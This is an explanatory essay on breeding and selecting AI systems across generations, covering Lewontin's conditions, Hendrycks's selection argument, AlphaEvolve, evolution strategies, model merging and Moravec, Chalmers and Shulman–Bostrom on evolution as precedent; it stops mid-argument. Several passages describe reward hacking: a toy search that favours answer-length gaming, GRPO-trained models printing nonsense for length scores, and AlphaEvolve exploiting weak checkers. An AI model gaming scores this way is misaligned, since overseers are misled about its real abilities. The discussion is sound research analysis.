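# Artificial selection of AI systems across generations: proposals, the evolutionary analogy and its risks

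## What selection across generations means for AI

Artificial selection, or breeding, means choosing which members of a population leave descendants, over enough generations that the population changes. Farmers bred cattle and wheat this way long before anyone knew about genes. Developers can do much the same with AI systems by making many variants, measuring how each one behaves, deriving the next batch from those that do best, and repeating the process. Some researchers have proposed this as a way to produce more capable AI, or AI of better character. Others think something like it is already happening without anyone planning it, and they worry about where it leads. Both groups draw on evolutionary biology, so it helps to know what biologists and philosophers mean by selection and how little it takes for it to occur.

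Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to selective breeding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts his argument, a pigeon breeder creates new breeds by choosing which birds reproduce. In the wild, hunger, disease, predators and a shortage of nesting sites prevent some animals from reproducing. Animals with useful traits reproduce more often, so the population changes without anyone choosing which ones breed.

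### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the first version and later reworded it. In the form most useful here, selection changes a population when:

1. individuals differ in their traits (variation);
2. offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity);
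3. individuals with different traits leave different numbers of offspring, because of those traits (differences in fitness).

The 1970 wording required something stronger than the second condition, that fitness itself pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why this requirement is too strong. If tall individuals have more children than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children anyone has.

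In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applies the conditions for natural selection to AI. He finds variation in the different goals, planning abilities and pictures of the world that AI agents could have, since companies, armies and private users will all want different ones. Heredity, which he calls retention, is present when developers copy or modify an earlier system, or when a new system imitates an old one. Fitness differs because people copy and imitate some systems more than others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, apply evolutionary terms to AI in a similar way: a generation is one cycle of improvement, the offspring are modified models or agents, and reproductive success means that the developer keeps a candidate because of its evaluation results.

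Selection requires that variants reproduce at different rates because of their traits. If they merely happen to reproduce at different rates, the cause could be drift, which is change by luck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For example, if a disk failure destroys three of a laboratory's six models, the mix of models changes, but a different three could survive if the accident happened again. A noisy test causes a milder form of the same problem, because part of every score is luck and so the breeder chooses partly at random.

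How quickly organisms reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one type every day and the other every second day. Every individual has two offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, so the first takes over. A line of models that its developer renews every month has the same sort of advantage over a line renewed every year.

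### What can be a parent

In the simplest case, the parent is a program and the child is a copy with one line changed at random. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. For these systems, the usual parent is a checkpoint, a saved state of the weights. A developer who trains a checkpoint further on new material (fine-tuning) gets a child that inherits nearly everything. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, so the child has more than one parent. A new model can also learn from an older model's outputs, and it then inherits some of the older model's behaviour but none of its weights.

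In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) count a model's weights as inherited, along with any prompts, stored memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) that persist from one version to the next. They want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of all of these.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Each program proposes descendants, and humans decide how much computing power those descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. A designed successor might have little in common with its designer after a single generation, whereas mutations in DNA are mostly small and undirected.

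Hendrycks and Godfrey-Smith set different standards for heredity. Hendrycks accepts any influence of earlier systems on later ones, even the reuse of an architecture or a dataset to train a model from scratch. Godfrey-Smith requires parent and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. I think the difference matters a good deal for AI. If every company trains on nearly the same text by nearly the same methods, each new model is strongly influenced by earlier models in general but may resemble its own predecessor hardly more than it resembles a competitor's. Heredity in the sense selection needs is then weak. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a related point in *The Selfish Machine*, arguing that as developers share improvements across lineages, the lines of descent tangle and natural selection explains less.

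Heredity in AI is stronger than in animals in another respect. A dog that learns to open a gate does not pass the skill on to its puppies, but a network stores what it learns in its weights, so every copy has it. Lo and Zhao call this Lamarckian evolution, after the older theory that organisms pass on what they acquire in life, and it can be fast. In their simulations of a population adjusting to a changed environment, recovering 99 percent of the lost growth takes 223 generations when learning closes a hundredth of the remaining gap each generation, and 22 when it closes a tenth.

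### Breeders, and what a breeder has to go on

Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant for biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that breeding fully satisfies the conditions, but they argue that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will emerge. For example, dog breeders kill aggressive animals or keep them from mating, which produces mostly meek dogs, an unlikely result of unguided competition.

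Domestication is usually defined by human control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a corresponding distinction for AI between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. There is still disagreement about how secure human control is.

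Breeders are limited because they judge the phenotype but copy the genotype. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026), in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, define the genotype as a type that describes a set of hereditary constituents, such as DNA, and the phenotype as a set of characteristics. In an AI system, the genotype is the weights and code, and the phenotype is what the system does when run. Two systems with quite different weights can behave alike on every test, but what their descendants do will depend on the weights.

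### An evolutionary algorithm in miniature

An evolutionary algorithm is a search program that repeatedly varies a set of candidates, scores them with a rule called the fitness function, and selects among them. A small invented example shows how this works and how it can go wrong.

Suppose a developer wants a program that solves logic puzzles and tests candidates on twenty multiple-choice questions. By an oversight, the right answer is often the longest one. Each candidate inherits one number for how many questions it gets right by reasoning and another for how many more it gets right by picking the longest option. The fitness function gives one point for each right answer. After each round, the developer keeps the best two candidates and makes two copies of each, randomly changing one of each copy's two numbers by one or two points. The two parents and four copies form the next generation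 of six.

| Generation | Candidates (reasoning + longest option = score) | Average score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 3+1=4; B 6+1=7; C 2+2=4; D 2+5=7; E 4+1=5; F 1+3=4 | 5.2 | B, D |
| 2 | B 6+1=7; D 2+5=7; from B: G 7+1=8, H 5+1=6; from D: I 2+7=9, J 1+5=6 | 7.2 | G, I |
| 3 | G 7+1=8; I 2+7=9; from G: K 8+1=9, L 7+0=7; from I: M 2+9=11, N 3+7=10 | 9.0 | M, N |

As a search for high scores this has gone well. The average has risen from 5.2 to 9.0 and the best score from 7 to 11. A formula known as the Price equation, which Harris derives in his paper, divides such a rise into two parts:

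$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \overline{(z' - z)}$$

Here $z$ is any trait, $f$ is the number of descendants an individual leaves, including itself if it survives, and $z'$ is the average value of the trait among those descendants. The first term is the change due to selection. The second is the average change between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of descendants. Between generations 1 and 2 the average score rises by 2.0 points, 1.83 from selection and 0.17 from mutation. Mutation's share is small, but without it no candidate could ever have scored above 7, the best score in the first generation.

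The developer sees only the total scores, not how they break down, and so cannot tell B from D in the first generation, though B solves three times as many puzzles. By the end of the third round, B's line is gone. The winner, M, scores 11 but can solve only two puzzles. The last cut alone lowers the average number of puzzles solved by reasoning from 4.8 to 2.5, while the survivors' average score rises to 10.5. This outcome was partly chance. With luckier mutations in B's line, the developer would have ended up with a reasoner, and the total scores could have been the same.

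Real developers can look at more than a total score, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, expect the evaluation of increasingly complex evolvable systems to be inevitably "phenotypic", so that a rare and catastrophic failure could escape testing. A larger search doesn't help if the score is wrong either. Lo and Zhao prove, for their model, that a system searching towards a mistaken target improves by its own measure exactly as fast as it would towards the right one, and that extra variants only get it to the wrong place sooner. Extra variants also have diminishing returns. In one set of their simulations with a correct target, adaptation took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. In their model, a competing lineage that already behaves correctly can eventually outgrow the mistaken one, because reproduction depends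 on actual outcomes. The puzzle developer has no such remedy, having selected by score alone and already discarded B's line.

### Gradient descent works on one candidate

Most current AI systems get their abilities mainly from gradient descent, which needs no population. A training program runs a single network on some examples and measures the error. It calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For example, if a network has one weight $w$ and its error is $(w-3)^2$, then at $w = 1$ the error is 4 and its slope is −4. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from $w$ brings it to 1.4 and lowers the error to 2.56. Training repeats this process many times, on networks with billions of weights.

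An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need the slope, so it can work with any score, even a human judge's opinion or whether a program ran without crashing. But it has to try a change to find out what the change does, while gradient descent gets far more guidance from each measurement. Gradient descent still follows the same score, so on the flawed puzzle test it would adjust the weights just as strongly for a point earned by picking the longest option as for one earned by reasoning. Developers can also combine the two methods by training each candidate with gradient descent and then selecting among the trained candidates.

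### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains five versions of a model, tests them, releases the best and deletes the rest. The versions vary, and if the tests guided the choice, survival depended on their traits. But none of them has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith calls the biological equivalent "culling" and reports that the standard definitions treat it differently. Lewontin's 1970 wording can count a difference in survival as a difference in fitness, while his later wording requires offspring. Godfrey-Smith himself considers culling a part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Earnshaw-White's counterexample to the heredity requirement, a population whose members inherit nothing from their parents and which still evolves to a stable equilibrium because some types survive better.

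For AI, I think it matters most whether improvements can accumulate. If the company chooses only once, the most it can get is the best of the five versions. If it then builds its next five from the winner's weights, or trains them on the winner's outputs, the second condition holds and the company is a breeder in the full sense. If it instead returns to the recipe that all five versions shared, the next batch loses whatever set the winner apart.

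The other case is users gradually switching to the chatbot they prefer. Boudry and Friederich think that many markets satisfy all three conditions: products vary, new products descend from old ones, and consumers' purchases decide which lines continue. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay based on that paper, Boudry (2025) gives the succession from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as an example of descent. Chatbots clearly vary, but heredity depends on the companies, because gaining users does not by itself create a new model. New users bring in revenue and give the company a reason to build its next version on the current one, or a competitor a reason to imitate it.

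The third condition is the doubtful one. Hendrycks draws a parallel with web browsers, saying that Chrome spread because people liked its features while Internet Explorer died out. But he also notes that Microsoft for a time prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and required it to access certain websites. If people use a chatbot because it came with their phone, its success is weak evidence about the chatbot's own traits, and the third condition fails for those traits.

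Even when users choose a model on its merits, it is odd to call them breeders, because they want help with a letter or a piece of code and give no thought to which model should have successors. Darwin called the equivalent on farms "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. This is still artificial selection, because the company decides what to copy and develop, but users' preferences supply much of the fitness function. Selecting on those preferences is open to the same mistake as selecting on the puzzle test. Hendrycks observes that people are more likely to adopt a product if it is useful or only appears to be.

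## Proposals to evolve capable AI, from Turing to language-model search

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed breeding an intelligent machine. He introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and then asked how anyone could write a program good enough to win it. He doubted that the program would need more than a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

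Turing's shortcut was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little built-in mechanism that a programmer could easily imitate it. Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine is the hereditary material, changes to that structure are mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection.

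Turing expected this to go faster than evolution. He called survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them more quickly. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing still wanted some randomness. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and since many behaviours probably would, he thought random tries were better than a systematic search, which may have to work through an enormous region with no solutions first.

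Scoring is the most laborious part of Turing's scheme, because the experimenter has to educate every candidate before judging it. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Only the child program, not its education, passes to the next generation, whereas a copy of one of today's neural networks keeps everything the original learned.

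### From evolved automata to AI-generating algorithms

Early work in evolutionary computation used selection, as Turing had proposed, but mostly left out his directed mutations. In *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* (1966), Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Such a machine has a few internal states, and each time it reads a symbol, it follows a fixed table to print a symbol and move to another state. A mutation added or deleted a state or changed an entry in the table, and the machines that predicted best became the next parents.

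John Holland set out genetic algorithms in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). They typically write each candidate as a string of bits and rely heavily on crossover, which cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the ends. If 11110000 and 00001111 cross in the middle, one child is 11111111. Two lines that have each solved half of a problem can in this way produce a descendant that solves all of it. (The other child, 00000000, gets neither half.)

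*Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) describes livestock breeding as artificial selection combined with natural reproduction. In a computer, the experimenter also designs the reproduction and can cross more than two parents. The field's successes it mentions include an evolved boom for satellites and an inventory of evolved programs that competed with human work. These solved particular engineering problems and were far from general intelligence.

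Jeff Clune returned to the larger aim of building general AI in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He contrasted the manual route, in which researchers discover the necessary components one by one and then have to fit them together, with building a system that searches for the components itself. Clune wanted this system to learn the network's architecture, the rule by which the network learns, and the environments in which it trains. The search could use evolution, gradient descent or both. His main evidence that it could succeed was that biological evolution had produced human intelligence, though this took an amount of computation that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had tried to estimate in 2012.

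### Language models as mutators

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs and uses a language model to write the mutations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
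3. It puts these programs into a prompt with their scores, some of their output and instructions for proposing changes.
4. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with.
5. The system applies the edits to the parent and runs the resulting child through the evaluation function.
6. It stores promising children in the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

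Only the marked code varies. The child inherits the parent's code apart from the edits, and it may also include ideas from the other programs in the prompt, so it has one main parent and several minor ones.

A database that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve's design draws on two older methods, separate sub-populations ("islands") and MAP-Elites. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) explains how MAP-Elites works in OpenEvolve, an open-source engine resembling AlphaEvolve. The archive is a grid in which each cell holds a different kind of program. A new program enters its cell only if the cell is empty or it outscores the program already there, so programs compete mainly with others of the same kind. Such an archive could have kept candidate B in the puzzle example, but only if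 the developer had recorded something that distinguished B from D, such as how often each picked the longest option.

For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search method. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave each program a fixed time, for instance 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and scored it by the best result it reached. One slow call to a language model can then produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score best early in a run, while programs that refine a nearly finished solution tend to score best later.

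### What the searches have found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points and recorded the lowest count the program reached and how often it did so. It also rounded the method's coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the method would be exact. The winning changes took 15 mutations. In all, AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

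Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent and beat it in about 20 percent. Some of the gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

Google used other results in its own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. A better way of dividing up matrix multiplications sped up one routine by 23 percent and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1 percent. Since Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's mutations, AlphaEvolve had slightly sped up the development of its own successors. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say each round of this feedback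 takes months.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. It had also raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14 to over 88 percent. Other groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Most systems start each run from scratch and have to rediscover similar ideas, so *EvoMem* (2026) adds a memory that stores successful mutations from one run and uses them to guide the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies this kind of loop to the coding agent's own code.

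By late 2026, researchers had applied the method to quantum computing. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models propose circuits while an independent evaluator verified and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the resulting circuits needed significantly fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation) than the best earlier designs. In the eighth, the search found a new design for a step in modular arithmetic.

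### Why a language model mutates better than chance

Evolving programs is an old idea, but mutation was its weak point because a random change to a program's text usually breaks the program. Researchers therefore wrote rules by hand for which changes were allowed. Novikov and colleagues note that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field. A language model trained on a large amount of code can propose changes without hand-written rules.

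One change to the matrix-multiplication program shows the difference. The evolved version replaces Adam, a standard training routine, with a variant called AdamW. AdamW needs an extra setting, weight decay, and another part of the program now supplies a range of values for it. Either edit would be useless or harmful without the other. A random process would have to produce both by chance, while a programmer, or a model trained on programmers' work, would naturally make them together.

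Language models can also use information that the score doesn't contain. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry, and at first it found only fairly large ones. When they told it that a construction of a certain smaller size was possible, without saying how to build it, AlphaEvolve immediately did better and eventually reached that size. Turing had already pointed out that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments, and he wanted a language for giving instructions as well.

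*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar use of feedback in a competitive game. Each candidate is a strategy of 500 to 1,700 lines of code, which the model writes by revising a parent strategy after seeing how the parent did against each opponent. These separate results show which opponent exposed a weakness, which a single overall score would not. Turing hoped an experimenter would do something similar by tracing a weakness to its cause.

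Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. Results got worse when they used only a small language model, when they left background information out of the prompt, and when they turned off evolution and kept feeding the model the same starting program. So both the model's quality and the accumulation of changes matter. But none of these tests replaced the model with random edits, so the evidence that its edits are better than random ones is indirect. The comparison with AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, is also suggestive. FunSearch used smaller models and needed millions of samples to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. However, many other things changed between the two systems.

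Georgiev and colleagues found that a run using only expensive models sometimes did worse than one that also occasionally called cheaper, weaker models. They suggest that the weaker models' mutations, though worse on average, added variety.

### What a search costs, and what it can score

The cost of a search comes from calling the model and running the evaluator. On one fairly easy problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one costing 15 to 30 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word). On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Running more searches in parallel gave results sooner but took more calls in total.

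Evaluation can take far more computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To reduce this, AlphaEvolve can put candidates through increasingly difficult tests and drop the weak ones early. *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* (Gibney, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the system was still too resource-intensive for DeepMind to offer freely. By July 2026 Google was selling it to cloud customers at a price that depends on the size of the task and the length of the search, according to the Chinese trade-press report *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* (钟, 2026).

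People also have to write the evaluator, which may be the hardest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *EvoMaestro* (2026) notes that existing systems give experts little means of steering a run once it has started. The experimenter writes the criteria in advance and the program applies them thousands of times, whereas in Turing's scheme the experimenter judged each machine in person.

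Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it only works on tasks a computer can check. A computer can count multiplications or time a routine thousands of times without help. If each score required a laboratory experiment or a week of an expert's attention, the search would slow to that pace. A language model can do some of the judging, such as grading how simple a program is, but then the search inherits that model's mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap models, as well as checkers that tested a condition only at selected points when it should have held everywhere.

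As safeguards, Google's engineers tested the job-scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and limited it to ranking machines that another program had already found suitable. When the search changed the code that runs a model's attention mechanism, automatic tests compared the outputs of the old and new code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

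Formal proof lets computers check programs that they cannot fully test. Ordinary computers, for example, can test quantum programs only on small or restricted cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents that write quantum programs along with proofs of their correctness and resource use, and the proof checker Lean verifies these proofs. The programs improved on earlier ones by up to 1.4 times for parallel search and 290 times for arithmetic. The agents share results through wikis and discuss ideas at organised conferences, which differs from AlphaEvolve's loop. An evolutionary search could use the same kind of checker, although someone would still have to state formally what the program should do.

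### Evolution strategies for fine-tuning

Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can change a language model's weights, whereas AlphaEvolve leaves them fixed. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made this work on models with up to eight billion weights. It had long seemed hopeless for large models, because a random change to billions of weights appeared very unlikely to help.

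Their method makes $N$ copies of a model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on the task. It then combines the noise from all the copies into a single update:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad Z_n = \frac{R_n - R_{\text{mean}}}{R_{\text{std}}}$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ is the parent's list of weights, $\varepsilon_n$ is the random noise for copy $n$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Copy $n$ has the weights $\theta_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_n$ and the score $R_n$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. $Z_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which that score lies above or below the average.

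In the earlier example, the network has one weight, $w = 1$, and its error is $(w-3)^2$. Its score here is minus the error. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two copies that draw noise of +1 and −1, the copies have weights 1.5 and 0.5 and score −2.25 and −6.25. Their $Z$ values are +1 and −1. The sum is $(+1)(+1) + (-1)(-1) = 2$, and dividing by two copies gives 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the weight moves to 1.4. Gradient descent moved it to the same value, but this method doesn't require calculating a slope.

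All the weights vary, and each copy's score is the reward it earns on the task. Inheritance is unusual in that no copy survives, and the next parent is the old parent plus a blend of the noise from all the copies. A copy that scores below average has a negative $Z$, so it moves the next parent away from itself, which an unsuccessful animal cannot do to its species.

Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30, while earlier work used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. They compared the method with reinforcement learning, the usual way to fine-tune a model on a score. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and training makes the words in high-scoring answers more likely. They tested both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The table gives the percentage of puzzles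 each model solved. PPO and GRPO are two standard forms of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
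| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods evaluated the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution strategies settings throughout, so the comparison, if anything, favoured reinforcement learning. However, it covered only one kind of puzzle and fairly small models.

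The method also saves memory, because it doesn't trace errors back through the network and stores only the random seeds that regenerate the noise, not the noise itself. In most cases it needed less than a fifth as many evaluations as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

### Does it cheat less?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to answer briefly, and scored each answer only on how close its length was to that of a short correct answer. A model could therefore score well by printing a few characters of nonsense. Models trained with GRPO sometimes did this when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty,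 yet never did this in four runs at each of two settings. They also drifted less from the original than GRPO models with similar scores.

Their explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes the goal as maximising the average score of the noisy copies:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

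If a trick works only at one precise setting of the weights, most slightly altered copies of the model will fail at it and the average score will be low. This plausibly protects against fragile tricks, but not against ones that survive small changes to the weights. A model that always picks the longest option in a multiple-choice test would probably still do so after such a change, so its altered copies would score well too. One task in which cheating meant printing nonsense isn't enough to show whether evolution strategies resist this kind of cheating.

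*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) studied how the method improves models during fine-tuning on Countdown and Sudoku. At intervals, it tested 300 noisy copies of the model at each of several noise levels. After 100 rounds, stronger noise consistently lowered the copies' scores. Yet training could still improve the parent at a noise level where the copies were generally worse than it was. This is possible because the formula compares the copies only with one another. Even if every copy is worse than the parent, the least bad ones still indicate a useful direction, whereas a breeder who kept only offspring better than their parents would have none to keep.

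Small populations may suit fine-tuning because the model already has most of the abilities it needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining, in which a model first learns language from a large body of text, needs large populations. Its method gives every generated answer its own noise, which allows populations orders of magnitude larger than the hundred or so used in comparable work.

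### Merging existing models

Evolutionary merging starts from models that are already trained. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI set out the best-known version in *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (2025). The simplest merge averages the weights of two models. If a weight is 0.8 in model A and 0.2 in model B, a recipe of 70 percent A and 30 percent B gives 0.62. The proportions can differ from layer to layer, and finding good ones by hand is largely guesswork.

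An evolutionary algorithm tries many recipes. It builds a merged model from each, scores the model on sample problems, and picks new recipes similar to the successful ones. The algorithm therefore varies only a short list of proportions, rather than the models' billions of weights. Each merged model inherits its weights from all the source models. Akiba and colleagues also evolved a second type of merge, which keeps the weights unchanged and selects a path through the layers of different models, so that a text might pass through some of A's layers and then some of B's.

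In their main experiment, they combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. The three source models solved 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 percent of a set of Japanese mathematics problems, and the best model made by merging their weights solved 52.0 percent. The merged model combined abilities that had developed in separate lines, as offspring do in Holland's crossover.

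The search needs no gradient training, so most of its computation goes to building and testing the merges. It needs little computation only because others have already trained the source models. Averaging requires models with the same architecture, and it works best when they share an ancestor, as these three did, all having been fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Guodong Du and colleagues, in *Knowledge fusion by evolving weights of language models* (2024), apply mutation and crossover directly to the weights of a population of fine-tuned models, and keep the offspring that perform better than their parents on test data.

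Merging depends on how the models are scored as much as the other methods do. Akiba and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Without the second condition, a merged model could have scored well by reasoning in English.

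## Shulman and Bostrom on the computing power needed to repeat evolution

Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms relied on the fact that blind variation and selection have already produced general intelligence once. People in AI had argued from that precedent for decades. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, pointed out that intelligence had evolved on more than one branch of the animal kingdom. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves. Yet Moravec describes a film in which an octopus probes a corked fishbowl at length, retreats to its lair several times, and finally pulls out the cork to get at the lobster inside. If intelligence had evolved more than once, Moravec argued, engineers should be able to produce it "in short order".

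Moravec, a roboticist, compared AI with flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, engineers had far surpassed these animals. He thought AI mainly needed faster computers, just as aeroplanes had mainly needed a strong enough engine. He estimated that computers were a million times too slow and expected that electronics could make up the difference within ten years.

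In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a reworking of the same essay, Moravec spelled out the underlying premise that if something evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He also replaced "in short order" with a time span like that of other technologies. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

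Not everyone thought hardware was the obstacle. The files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy contain some *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), whose writer doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. The philosopher David Chalmers also thought software was the bigger bottleneck, but he still found the precedent persuasive. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

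1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Here "AI" means AI of at least human level and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people should be much faster than evolution because they have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked.

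He also notes that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complicated to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He replies by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, but the worry about luck then applies to the first premise instead.

### Two arguments from one precedent

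Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that people had been drawing two different arguments from the precedent. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is manageable by some method or other:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
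3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

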